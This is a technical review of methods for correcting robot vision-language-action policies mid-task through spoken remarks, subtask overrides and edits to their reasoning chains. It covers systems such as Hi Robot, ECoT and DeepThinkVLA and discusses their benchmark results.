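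On most of the company's robots, π0.7 carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement before it computes the next chunk, so a new subtask can start to affect the robot in under a second. The policy can also receive pictures of what the scene should look like a few moments later, which a separate image model generates from the subtask and the current camera view. These pictures can show details that the words leave out, such as how to grip a door handle. The system generates new pictures whenever the subtask changes, but the robot doesn't wait for them, so the policy may briefly have the new words and the old pictures after an override.

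Ai and colleagues tested live coaching on three kitchen tasks: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer, and toasting a bagel. The robot data contained no examples of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other sources. The tasks took up to five minutes, and the researchers say that asking for the whole task at once would not work, so a person gave one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". With this coaching, π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models, which performed very poorly, and the generated pictures improved its results further.

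Every model in that comparison received coaching, so it measures how well each one follows commands, not how much coaching adds. Physical Intelligence also writes that π0.7 does the air-fryer task much more effectively with coaching than without, and illustrates this with videos. The comparison with earlier models is the stronger evidence, and it supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion about the ceiling because the outcome depended on which low-level policy received the commands.

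Two other experiments tested abilities that an override relies on. In kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 and its successor π0.6. Ai and colleagues also told the robot to do the opposite of what it had learned in a scene, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Corrections often have to overcome a habit in the same way. π0.7 again did much better than the earlier models, but it needed the generated pictures to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of its training.

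### Which failures a subtask can fix

A subtask override is useful when the robot is going for the wrong object or has lost track of the plan. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* gives some idea of how common these failures are. It tested two VLAs, one of them π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks with new instructions, and one person categorized each failing instruction. For about half of them, the policy misunderstood a spatial reference. For example, when told to take "the middle bowl", it took the one in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row. For about a quarter, it went for the wrong object, and for 5–7% it finished the first step but abandoned the second. For the remaining 22–23%, the target was right but the movement was slightly too short, too weak or otherwise off.

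The paper's fixed adjustments to the robot's movements work only for that last group. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, the adjustment raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials, and a new object from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot never got past the first step.

A subtask command, by contrast, can specify the next step or a different object, but not that the gripper should go two centimeters lower. The paper didn't test whether naming the next step would have helped with the shirt or the boxes. Its classification suggests that a person correcting a VLA would more often need to change the target or the plan than the size of a movement. In YAY Robot's bag packing, where tolerances were tight, people needed both kinds of correction, and the vocabulary included "pick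 up the tape holder" as well as "go lower".

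## Letting the model turn a user's remark into a new subtask

To override a subtask, a user has to think of a command that the robot can carry out. But people often say only what is wrong, as in "that's not trash", and expect the listener to work out what to do. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to generate a new subtask from the remark and the camera images.

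### How a remark reaches the robot

Hi Robot's two policies both started as PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. One copy learned to write subtasks. The other is the basis of π0, the VLA that serves as the low-level policy. They work as follows:

z, r = π_h(images, user's words)

a = π_l(images, joint positions, z)

Here z is the subtask and r is an optional spoken reply. The user's words can be an opening request or a later remark. As in YAY Robot, the low-level policy never receives the original request.

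The high-level policy normally runs once a second, but a typed or spoken remark from the user triggers it immediately. If its output includes a reply such as "Sorry!", the software plays the reply aloud and passes only the subtask to the low-level policy.

Some remarks, like "leave it alone", interrupt the task without ending it. Once the robot has complied, the user can signal that it may return to the previous command. Shi and colleagues do not describe an automatic way to decide when a remark no longer applies.

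### From "that's not trash" to an open gripper

In one rollout, the user asks, "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?" Partway through, the high-level policy outputs "pick up plastic bowl", which is a mistake because the bowl is a dish. The gripper is already holding the bowl when the user says "that's not trash."

The user doesn't name an object or a movement. The images show that the gripper is holding a bowl, so "that" must mean the bowl. The user asked for the dishes to stay where they are, so the bowl belongs on the table. The model outputs "open gripper", and the low-level policy puts the bowl back down. The robot then throws away a chip bag.

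The same remark would call for a different subtask if the request or the robot's situation were different. If the user had asked the robot to clear the whole table, the bowl would belong in the bin for dishes. If the robot had only been reaching for the bowl, opening the gripper would have achieved nothing. A model that received the words without the images could not distinguish between these cases.

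The high-level policy's input contains no record of its earlier subtasks. Once the bowl is back on the table, the scene looks much as it did before the mistake, so without the user's remark, nothing in the input would keep the model from choosing the bowl again. The system must store the remark separately to use it in later tasks.

### Inventing remarks for existing recordings

Physical Intelligence had recordings of people teleoperating the robots, divided into segments of one to three seconds with labels like "pick up one piece of lettuce". To train a model to interpret remarks, the researchers needed examples of what users might say, which they generated by working backwards from the labels.

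For each segment, a large vision-language model received the images, the skill the robot performed next, and the skills it had already performed. The model then generated a user remark that could have led to that next skill. For "pick up KitKat", for example, it could generate the request "Can you get me something sweet?" and a reply in which the robot offers a KitKat. In training, the high-level policy received the images and the request, and learned to output the reply and "pick up KitKat".

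The researchers asked the generating model for several kinds of user remark, including ones that tell the robot what not to do and ones that adjust an earlier command as the task develops. The model could also use its general knowledge, for example by writing an exchange for the sandwich task in which the user mentions lactose intolerance and the robot says it will leave out the cheese.

The right answer in each example is a skill from the recordings, and the low-level policy was trained on the same skills, so the high-level policy learns to give commands that the robot can probably carry out. But the generating model can only invent reasons for things that operators did. If no operator put a bowl back after picking it up, this method could not produce an example in which a remark leads the robot to do so. The invented remarks may also differ from what real users say. Shi and colleagues trained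 a separate high-level policy for each type of task, so their results don't show whether one model could interpret remarks across all of them.

### Creating failures in simulation

In *RACER*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) had changed the robot's movements as well as the words. They started with 2,250 successful demonstrations in a simulator and picked out the moments when the gripper lined up with an object, grasped it or released it. A program added random noise to the recorded action at these moments so that the gripper ended up in the wrong place, then used the original action as the correction. Going straight back to the target could cause a collision during a grasp or release, so in those cases the program first moved the arm to an intermediate point. After discarding the attempts that still failed, the researchers had 10,159 new episodes.

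GPT-4-turbo, a language model, then wrote an instruction for each step, using the true positions of the objects and the type of failure. A typical instruction is to move slightly left because the gripper went too far right. The instructions averaged 18 words, compared with fewer than five for RT-H and YAY Robot. A vision-language model learned to write these longer instructions from the camera image, and a low-level policy learned to follow them.

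This teaches a robot to recover from a missed grasp, which Hi Robot's recordings were not designed to do. It wouldn't help much with the plastic bowl, because the robot grasped the bowl successfully and the user objected to its choice of item. The recovery examples also generally added only about two percentage points to RACER's success rate.

People can correct the model without imitating the long instructions. Dai and colleagues let a person rewrite the model's text where it seemed wrong, often with a short command. The person rewrote it on 24% of steps, and the success rate across 18 simulated tasks rose from 70.2% to 80.1%.

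### Results on three kinds of task

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running gave two scores. *Instruction accuracy* is the percentage of the high-level policy's outputs that fit both the user's words and the scene. *Task progress* is the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place.

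Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the scores, shown here as accuracy / progress:

| Source of the subtasks | Table | Sandwich | Groceries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 36 / 61 | 34 / 42 | 39 / 28 | 36 / 44 |
| GPT-4o | 35 / 63 | 13 / 56 | 41 / 72 | 30 / 64 |
| Hi Robot | 74 / 77 | 83 / 80 | 72 / 85 | 76 / 81 |
| Human expert | 100 / 82 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 89 |

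GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, was not trained on the robot data. The researchers gave it a list of common commands to choose from, but it still produced some nonsensical ones, such as "pick up bermuda triangle". It also issued commands to pick up new objects when the gripper was already full.

When π0 worked alone, it didn't respond to remarks and tended to default to behaviors such as clearing everything. Its accuracy score isn't fully comparable with the others because it writes no subtasks, so the evaluator had to guess which task it was attempting.

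The researchers also trained Hi Robot without the invented remarks. This version ignored corrections like "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had ruled them out. Its average scores were 46 and 39 points lower than the full system's. The chart in *Hi Robot* doesn't label which gap belongs to which score, but the order of the bars suggests 46 for accuracy and 39 for progress. If so, the version without invented remarks was about as accurate as GPT-4o.

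Another version trained π0 directly on the invented remarks, with no separate step for writing a subtask. By the same reading of the chart, it was 34 points behind in accuracy and 19 in progress. The invented remarks therefore seem to help most when a separate model turns them into subtasks.

Shi and colleagues describe the robot's execution as nearly flawless when a human expert writes the subtasks. Its progress averaged 89%, and 82% on the table task, so the low-level policy still made some mistakes when every command was right. Hi Robot was only eight points behind the expert in progress, even though about a quarter of its subtasks were wrong, possibly because it chooses a subtask every second and can replace a bad one before the gripper reaches anything.

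These scores combine results for opening requests, such as "bus all the yellowish things", with results for remarks made in the middle of a task, so none of them measures how often a correction succeeds. If, for example, 10 of every 100 subtasks came right after a remark, an accuracy of 76% could mean that the model got all 10 right, or that it got all 10 wrong and 76 of the other 90 right.

### Tests that score remarks separately

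Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robix*, scored interruptions separately. Robix is a high-level policy from ByteDance that also writes out its reasoning and talks to the user. The researchers inserted remarks like "Hold on. I still need it" at random moments in recorded tasks, then checked whether the model's next subtask was on a list of acceptable ones. The table compares the 110 interruption items with 119 items from tasks that began with a long request and had no interruption.

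| Model | Long requests | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 55.9% |
| Robix-7B, no written reasoning | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| Robix-7B, with reasoning | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Robix-7B, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 78.6% |
| Robix-32B, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 96.6% | 92.5% |

The two general-purpose models did much worse on interruptions than on long requests. Each extra stage of training made the smaller Robix model better at handling long requests but worse at handling interruptions. A combined score like Hi Robot's could hide such a decline.

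Robix's lead over the general models is probably smaller in practice. The interruptions in the test came from the same synthetic data as those Robix was trained on. On new scenarios acted out by people and mixing several kinds of instruction, Robix-32B scored 86.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.8%. The interruption test also gave each model an error-free history of the task, whereas users mostly correct robots that have just made an error.

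Dai and colleagues tested changing the robot's goal mid-task. Just before the robot put a lid on the right jar, for example, they replaced the written goal and told it, "No, I changed my mind, move to the orange jar instead." The robot then had to finish without help. RACER succeeded in 60 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 9 for RVT, the policy it was built on. The test covers the whole process from remark to finished task, but the remark needed little interpretation because it named both the movement and the object.

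*VITA-E* (2025) reports that a real robot switched tasks on a spoken request in 28 of 30 trials and made an emergency stop in all 30. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate for stopping could still be as high as 11%.

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of interpretation, with 120 household scenarios in which a new request arrives during a task. The robot must decide whether to act on the request at once, fit it into the current plan, leave it for later, or ask what the user means. Many scenarios come in pairs with almost the same wording but a different situation, so a system that considers only the words gets at least one of each pair wrong.

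In CIRRA, a language model translates the request into formal subtasks, and a set of rules then largely determines how they fit into the plan. With a model of eight billion parameters, the system chose the right response in 74.2% of scenarios. Of its 31 errors, 28 began with a wrong translation. When the researchers supplied the correct translation, the system made no errors, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because they had used the same principles behind the rules to decide which responses were correct.

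Using a larger language model, with 32 billion parameters, raised the scores a lot. CIRRA scored 91.6% with it, and the language model scored 87.5% when it chose the response directly, without the rules. These scenarios exist only as text, and adding a request is different from objecting to what the robot is doing. Even so, the results suggest that newer models would make fewer of the mistakes GPT-4o made in the Hi Robot trials.

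### Ways to misread a remark

In both of VITA-E's failures to switch tasks, the model didn't recognize the user's words as a command. It answered aloud and carried on with the old task. A system that can talk may therefore appear to accept a correction without changing the subtask.

A model can also interpret the user correctly but word the subtask in a way the low-level policy can't carry out. In the Robix trials, the policy could carry out "put the Oreo into the shopping basket" but not "put the biscuit box into the shopping basket". GPT-4o in particular tended to produce commands like the second. Hi Robot's training makes this problem less likely because the model learns to reuse the labels in the recordings.

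When a remark is ambiguous, asking the user a question is often the safest response. CIRRA generates a question when the action or its location is unclear, and offers a few possible answers. Most of its 31 errors were unnecessary questions rather than wrong actions. An unnecessary question takes some of the user's time but doesn't send the robot to the wrong place.

A slow answer can be as bad as a wrong one. Fang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes took more than 30 seconds to respond, and a robot that keeps moving could have thrown the bowl away by then.

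### When to interrupt and how to resume

A correct subtask can still do damage at the wrong moment. "Open gripper" works when the robot is holding a bowl just above the table, but the robot would drop the bowl if it were already carrying it to the trash. Fang and colleagues built this distinction into their training data, in which the robot stops or changes its plan if interrupted before the grasp, but first returns the object to the table if interrupted afterwards. *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes tests with new instructions before, during and after contact with an object, and counts a dropped object as a failure.

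Zhang and colleagues instead label each of a humanoid robot's skills as one it can abandon immediately, only at the next safe point, or only when the skill is finished. In 125 trials, CIRRA always interrupted at the right moment, while the best of the other planners did so 51.6% of the time on average. The comparison favors CIRRA because the other planners didn't use the labels. The researchers also excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object.

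The low-level policy may also fail to follow a new instruction. *DeRail* (2026) reports that policies often kept moving when the instruction changed mid-task to "remain still". VITA-E's emergency stop interrupts the robot at the system level, so it doesn't depend on the policy following an instruction. That seems the better design for a remark like "stop".

*RoboThink* found that reversing the robot's recent movements can help it switch to a new subtask when a person supplies the right instruction. This also worked when a model had to notice the mistake. In simulated tasks where the instruction swapped two objects, the model rewrote the instruction and the robot reversed its movements before starting again, which raised success from 52% to 88%. Reversing only after the model reported that the robot was off task was less effective.

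After handling an interruption, the robot still has to finish the original task. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) points out that existing robot navigation benchmarks don't systematically test this, and proposes scoring both the inserted task and the return to the original one. The robot has to resume from wherever the interruption left it, which may be a different room. In Hi Robot, the user decides when to resume, but the published scores don't show how often the robot then resumes the task correctly.

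## Rewriting the reasoning text a policy acts on

A robot carrying out the subtask "pick up the screwdriver" can still reach for a hammer. The command is correct and doesn't show which object the policy has mistaken for the screwdriver, so it contains nothing to correct. *Embodied chain-of-thought* (ECoT), which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy to write down where each object is as well as what to do next, and a person can rewrite any of this text.

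### The fields of the chain

The ECoT policy is a version of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters. Before acting, it writes six fields in a fixed order. The examples here come from a rollout in which the robot was already holding a mushroom.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What remains to be done | Put the mushroom in the white cup |
| Plan | The steps of the task | Move to the mushroom, pick it up, move to the cup, … |
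| Subtask | The current step, with a reason | Move to the cup |
| Move | A motion phrase, with a reason | Move down, because the cup is below the arm |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image | [111, 61] |
| Objects | A name and a box for each visible object | a white cup [124, 25, 176, 113] |

The restated task can make a vague instruction specific. In one rollout, the policy correctly restated "the leftmost object" as the pink toy. The move describes the next four time steps, and its training labels come from the robot's recorded motion, as in RT-H.

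For the rest of each training chain, an object detector supplied the boxes, and Gemini 1.0, a language model, wrote the plans and reasons from the instruction, a description of the scene and the list of motions in the demonstration. Gemini wrote each reason to fit a motion that had already happened, so the two normally agree in the training data. If a person changes "move left" to "move right" but leaves the sentence "the cup is to the left", the policy receives a mismatch that was rare in training. Changing both the motion and the reason is probably safer.

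### What an edit can reach

The policy writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the instruction and everything written so far. If I is the camera image, T the instruction, c₁ to c₆ the six fields and a the action, then

p(c₁, …, c₆, a | I, T) = p(c₁ | I, T) · p(c₂ | I, T, c₁) · … · p(c₆ | I, T, c₁, …, c₅) · p(a | I, T, c₁, …, c₆)

An edit to the plan, c₂, changes the input for the subtask and every field after it. If the policy regenerates those fields, they can adjust to the new plan without further edits from the person. An edit to the boxes, c₆, changes only the input for the action. The instruction T appears in every factor, so it can conflict with an edit, as in RT-H.

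This order is inconvenient when the mistake is about an object, because the policy chooses the move before it writes the boxes. In the mushroom example, it wrote that the cup was below the arm and chose "move down" before giving coordinates that seem to put the cup beside the gripper in the image. Correcting the box might still influence the action, but it would leave the wrong move in the chain.

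Zawalski and colleagues also trained a version that writes the boxes right after the plan, where a corrected box could influence both the subtask and the move. They changed the order mainly for speed, because the software could then reuse the boxes for several steps. This version also predicted the next four gripper positions, which gives an operator a rough preview of the arm's path. It succeeded in 60% of 106 trials, versus 69% for the original.

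In a 2026 system by Chen and colleagues, one model writes its reasoning and then a single command, and a separate low-level policy receives only the command. Editing the reasoning therefore has no effect unless the model then writes a new command. But if the command itself is edited, the policy receives no other text that could weaken the effect of the edit. The researchers suggest that this separation also means the policy learns fewer accidental associations between task, reasoning and action. Three of them also worked on ECoT, which the system outperformed on a real robot arm.

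### How long an edit lasts

In the basic version of ECoT, the policy writes a new chain at every time step from the new image and the original instruction. The previous chain isn't part of the input, so an edit affects only one action. If the scene looks much the same, the new chain will probably repeat the mistake.

To make an edit last, the software has to supply the edited text again at each step instead of letting the policy replace it. Zawalski and colleagues had already developed a way to do this to save time. Writing a chain increases the number of tokens per step from 7 to 350, but the model reads existing text much faster than it generates new text, so they kept parts of the chain for several steps. Updating the high-level reasoning only every five steps made the policy 24% faster. Its success rate was 72% instead of 63%, a difference of only about two trials out of 25.

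In an even faster version, one copy of the policy keeps updating the high-level reasoning while another copy acts on the latest text. With this design, the next update would overwrite a person's edit unless the software blocked it.

How long an edit should last depends on which field of the reasoning text it changes. A corrected plan can stay valid for most of the task, but a corrected move is right for only a few steps, so holding the whole chain for a fixed number of steps is a compromise.

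A system can also keep a record of what went wrong. Chen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to command their robot and gave the model the earlier images and commands as input. In one rollout, a command that specified a position in the image sent the robot to the wrong banana, so the model switched to motion phrases. An ECoT policy has no such record, so a person may have to correct the same mistake again.

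### From the wrong object to a new chain

Zawalski and colleagues describe a failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, in which the policy identified a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it. One of their examples of operator feedback is "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". The following chains are an invented illustration of how such a correction works. Before it, the policy might write:

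> Task: pick up the screwdriver. Plan: move to the screwdriver, grasp it, lift it. Subtask: move to the screwdriver. Move: the screwdriver is to the left, so move left. Gripper: (position). Objects: screwdriver (box around the hammer).

The operator sees the arm heading for the hammer, interrupts the robot and gives the correction. A language model receives the task, the old chain and the operator's words, and writes a replacement:

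> Task: pick up the screwdriver in the back right corner. Plan: move to the screwdriver, grasp it, lift it. Subtask: move to the screwdriver in the back right corner. Move: the screwdriver is to the right, so move right.

The software gives this text to the policy as if the policy had written it. The new text contains no coordinates, so the policy presumably goes on to write the gripper position and the boxes, and then produces an action. The software reuses the corrected chain for five steps, and then the policy writes its own again.

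The plan stays the same because it never mentioned a hammer. The correction has to change the screwdriver's location and the direction of movement.

This can still fail. The image hasn't changed, so the policy may again put the box labeled "screwdriver" around the hammer, and the action would then depend on a chain with the correct move but the wrong box. Five steps is also short compared with the average training demonstration, which lasts about 42. If the arm is still closer to the hammer when the policy resumes writing its own chains, it may turn back toward the hammer.

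### The correction experiment of 2024

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on a real robot arm. A human operator could interrupt each rollout once and comment in ordinary language, for example "release the mushroom now!" or "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the policy's reasoning chain, and the software kept the new chain fixed for five steps.

ChatGPT received text but no camera image, so it could use the coordinates in the old chain but couldn't check whether the operator was right. The prompt included five examples of feedback and rewritten chains. Most of the feedback was about the next movement, such as "go right" or "close", and ChatGPT had to build a consistent chain around it. In one example, the new chain stopped at the subtask, which would leave the policy to choose the movement.

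The researchers tested corrections on three of their hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. Without help, the policy had succeeded in 32% of trials on average. The paper reports that the success rate increased "by 48%" with one correction per rollout.

A later account of this experiment gives the result as a rise from 32% to 80%. The original text doesn't state the 80%, but it is almost certainly what the researchers meant. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the percent sign for percentage points, as when they describe the gap between 44% and 66% as 22%. A relative increase of 48% would raise the success rate to only 47%.

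The text also doesn't give the number of trials. The correction experiment was probably small, because the main results for the broader groups that include these tasks have percentages consistent with 10 to 12 trials per group and camera angle. With 25 trials, for example, 32% and 80% would be 8 and 20 successes. A gap that large would be unlikely to be due to luck, but the exact gain would be uncertain.

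The 32% baseline may be somewhat too low. The researchers chose tasks on which the policy had already done badly, and some of those failures may have been bad luck, so a second set of trials without help might have scored higher. The broader groups had success rates of 30%, 50% and 42% from the usual camera angle, an average of 41%.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter VLA, also received one correction per rollout. They don't write a reasoning chain, so ChatGPT added the operator's feedback to the task instruction instead. Neither policy benefited as much as ECoT, according to the text, which gives no numbers. On their project page, Zawalski and colleagues say the corrected ECoT policy did better than both, whether or not those two received the modified instructions.

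This comparison doesn't show that a long chain is the best form for a correction. OpenVLA was trained on instructions for whole tasks, whereas the ECoT policy learned to connect phrases like "move right" with actions throughout its training. A policy that writes only a motion phrase might have gained as much.

The experiment also did not include deliberately wrong rewrites of the chain. Testing these would show more directly whether the actions depend on the chain's content.

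### Which fields help a policy choose actions

The ECoT researchers did not test which part of the rewritten chain made the difference. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, provides indirect evidence. It trains the same vision-language model with different fields of the reasoning chain and measures its success on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks. The evidence is indirect because nobody edited the fields, which the model wrote itself before predicting an action.

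Without a chain, the model succeeded in 19.0% of trials. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Fields the model wrote | Change |
|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Subtask | −0.6 |
| Reasoning about the subtask | −1.0 |
| Movement | +4.1 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 |
| Movement and reasoning | +5.2 |
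| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 |
| All fields | +8.2 |

The drops of about one point may be noise, but the movement and the path clearly helped more than any other single field. High-level text became useful when the model also wrote a movement or a path. This suggests changing the movement along with the subtask when correcting a chain. If only the subtask is changed, the policy still has to work out the movement, which may be where it went wrong.

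These tests measure how much a field helps in training, not how much correcting it would help, because the model wrote its own boxes and a person might supply better ones. The quality of the training labels also matters. When the researchers first trained the model on a large set of real recordings with automatically generated labels, the boxes lowered success by 6.1 points and the gripper positions by 5.6. The labels were inconsistent between nearly identical images. Leaving the chain out of half of the training examples reduced the drops to 1.0 and 0.8 points.

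These recordings came from Bridge, the dataset ECoT used, and ECoT's boxes also came from an automatic detector. ECoT's policy may therefore have learned to write unreliable boxes, or to rely little on them when it acts. If it relies little on them, correcting a box would have little effect on its actions.

### Giving the policy a point, a box or a path

In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to use locations supplied by a user, who can click on a point where the robot should grasp, draw a box around the target, or sketch a path. The software converts this guidance into coordinates and adds them to the instruction. The policy then writes its reasoning chain, which consists of a plan, the target's location and a rough path for the gripper.

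The person doesn't have to rewrite the chain, because every field comes after the guidance and can take it into account. The correction is also easier to preserve, since each new chain depends on the point if the software keeps it in the input. But a point is only right while the object stays in the same place in the image, so the policy could act on an outdated point after the robot has picked the object up.

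Ling and colleagues generated training examples from about 306,000 recorded robot movements. They derived points, boxes and paths from automatic annotations, then added random errors to imitate imprecise users. They trained the policy both with and without this guidance, so it can also work without user input.

The researchers tested guidance in simulation, with objects the policy hadn't seen in training and with scenes that contained several similar objects. Even without guidance, the policy received a detailed written instruction.

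| Guidance | Unfamiliar objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| With a point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| With a box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

A box helped most when the policy didn't recognize the object, while a point was most useful for choosing between neighboring objects. A box can include part of the wrong object, and when the objects differed only in color, adding a box lowered the success rate from 45.8% to 41.6%.

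The researchers generated the guidance in these tests from the simulator's record of object positions rather than collecting it from people, so the results show what accurate guidance can do. A real user might click in a slightly wrong place. The policy accepts guidance at the start or in the middle of a task, but the results do not separate the two. When corrected during a task, the policy also has to recover from an arm position that is already wrong.

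The researchers also tested the policy on a real robot arm, which had to pick up familiar and unfamiliar objects from clutter or from among several identical ones. They report that points helped most when the objects were unfamiliar or when the instruction specified one of several candidates.

Paths helped much less in simulation, raising success from 27.8% to 30.5% on tasks that involved obstacles or restricted routes. But the software drew each path as a straight line from the gripper to the target. A person who saw an obstacle would draw the path around it, so this test is weak evidence of how useful hand-drawn paths would be.

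### Choosing what to correct

Ling and colleagues also removed one part of the chain at a time, without outside guidance. Success fell from 81.2% to 66.7% without the target's location, to 68.8% without the plan, and only to 78.1% without the gripper's path. The path's small effect seems to contradict the Xiaomi study, in which the path was the most useful field.

The two experiments measure different things. The Xiaomi researchers added one field to a policy that otherwise produced no text, while Ling and colleagues removed one field from a full chain, where the remaining fields could partly replace it. Their policy also has a separate movement network that can work out much of the path from its own camera images and the robot's joint readings if it knows the target. The 3.1-point difference is also small, amounting to three trials if each of the four tasks had 24, as the percentages suggest.

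The best field to correct therefore depends on the mistake and on the policy. If the robot is going for the wrong object, the correction needs to specify a location, which a point or box does more precisely than "the back right corner". If the target is right but the gripper is too low, changing the move is more direct. This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues found with a human operator. The plan is worth changing when its steps are wrong, preferably together with the current subtask and move.

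These corrections require the policy to write a reasoning chain while the robot is working. The Xiaomi researchers found that writing one before every action became a problem as they added training data. Pretraining such a policy on four robot datasets lowered its success on familiar VLABench tasks by 3.6 points. They attribute the drop to errors in the chain that carry over into the actions. Corrections to the chain rely on that same influence over the actions.

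Their final system, ERVLA, learns from written chains but normally acts without writing one. On real robots, it succeeded in 55% of 100 trials, compared with 24% for ECoT, but it also uses a newer vision-language model and a different method for generating movement. Training on chains helped even though the policy didn't write them at run time, since leaving them out of training lowered success on a simulated benchmark from 86.9% to 70.8%. ERVLA has a setting that turns written reasoning back on, which an operator would need to correct a chain. The researchers did not test whether its actions would follow a corrected chain.

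## Whether the robot's actions follow the edited text

Two 2026 studies tested whether the actions of the policy DeepThinkVLA depend on its reasoning text, and their results seem to conflict. Trinh and colleagues gave the robot an instruction naming the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning chain with a correct one, which recovered more than half of the success lost to the wrong instruction. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, made the policy's reasoning chains much more accurate, but its success rate did not change.

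### The policy in both studies

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the *DeepThinkVLA* policy from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The policy receives camera images and an instruction, writes a short chain of reasoning one token at a time, and then predicts ten steps of movement in a single pass. For the task "turn on the stove", a typical chain gives the positions of the stove and its knob, describes the arm as near the stove, and ends with the next step, which is to turn the knob.

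The policy first learned by imitation from about 273,000 camera frames with chains written by AI models. It then practiced in a simulator with reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs of successful attempts more likely. The reward was for finishing the task, with a small bonus for a correctly formatted chain, and did not depend on whether the chain was true.

Yin and colleagues argue that this second stage ties the text to the actions, because the policy comes to prefer chains that lead to success. However, every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so a policy that succeeds despite a wrong chain earns the same reward as one that succeeds because of a right one.

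### A correct chain against a wrong instruction

Trinh and colleagues ran their main test on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all start in the same scene with the same objects. The image therefore doesn't indicate which task the policy should do. A program created the errors by renaming objects, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

In the most important condition, the software ran the policy twice at every query. The first run used the current image and the correct instruction, and the software kept the resulting chain and discarded the actions. The second run used the same image, the wrong instruction and the saved chain, and the robot carried out the actions it produced. Each condition had 600 rollouts.

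| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | The chain for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%, a drop of 85.8 points. The correct chain raised it to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 points, or about 56% of the drop. Success rose on all ten tasks, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand experiments if the chain made no difference. The chain was the only input that still named the original goal, so the actions must depend on its content. This dependence also means that wrong text lowers success, as the 20.8-point drop with renamed objects shows.

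Before running the test, the researchers predicted that the robot would end up 5 to 15 points short of its normal success rate, which would mean regaining 83–94% of the loss. It ended up 38 points short. By the criteria they had set in advance, this result refuted their hypothesis that the chain, rather than the instruction, determines which object the policy goes for.

The missing 38 points have several possible causes. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the actions directly, or the policy may do badly whenever two texts conflict. The software that inserted the chain also duplicated the markers around it, which may have contributed. The researchers checked the effect of this duplication at only one moment of one task, where it was small.

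The average also combines tasks with very different results. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 10.0%.

In most live corrections, the instruction is right and the policy's text is wrong, but in this experiment the instruction was wrong and the software supplied a new chain up to 30 times per rollout. The wrong instruction also often named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the researchers didn't test whether this made recovery easier. The experiment shows that the chain can change what the robot does, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary correction would succeed.

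### Correctability and actionability

Karnik and colleagues tested the more usual case, in which the instruction is right but the reasoning chain contains a mistake. They distinguish two properties. *Correctability* is whether a system can detect that the reasoning is going wrong and improve it while the policy is still writing it. *Actionability* is whether the correction then changes the robot's behavior in the intended direction.

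Their system, TRUST, makes the corrections automatically. It relies on a *value model*, a separate vision-language model that reads the chain as the policy writes it and estimates

V(o, r₁…rₜ) = P(the finished chain will be correct | o, r₁…rₜ)

where o is the observation and r₁…rₜ are the tokens written so far.

To train the value model, the researchers had the policy write six chains for each scene, with more randomness than usual. They kept the scenes where the chains contradicted one another, for example about whether the gripper was holding something. Another AI model used the images to label each chain as correct or incorrect. A chain counted as incorrect if it misdescribed the scene or proposed the wrong action. The value model then learned to predict the label from any partial chain.

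When V falls below a threshold, TRUST starts steering. It takes the ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability of w ∝ p(w) · exp(β · g(w))

Here p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, and g(w) is the value model's estimate of the log-odds that the chain will be correct if w comes next. The constant β sets the strength of the steering and was 10 for DeepThinkVLA. The paper's formula also subtracts the average of g over the ten tokens, which has no effect once the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

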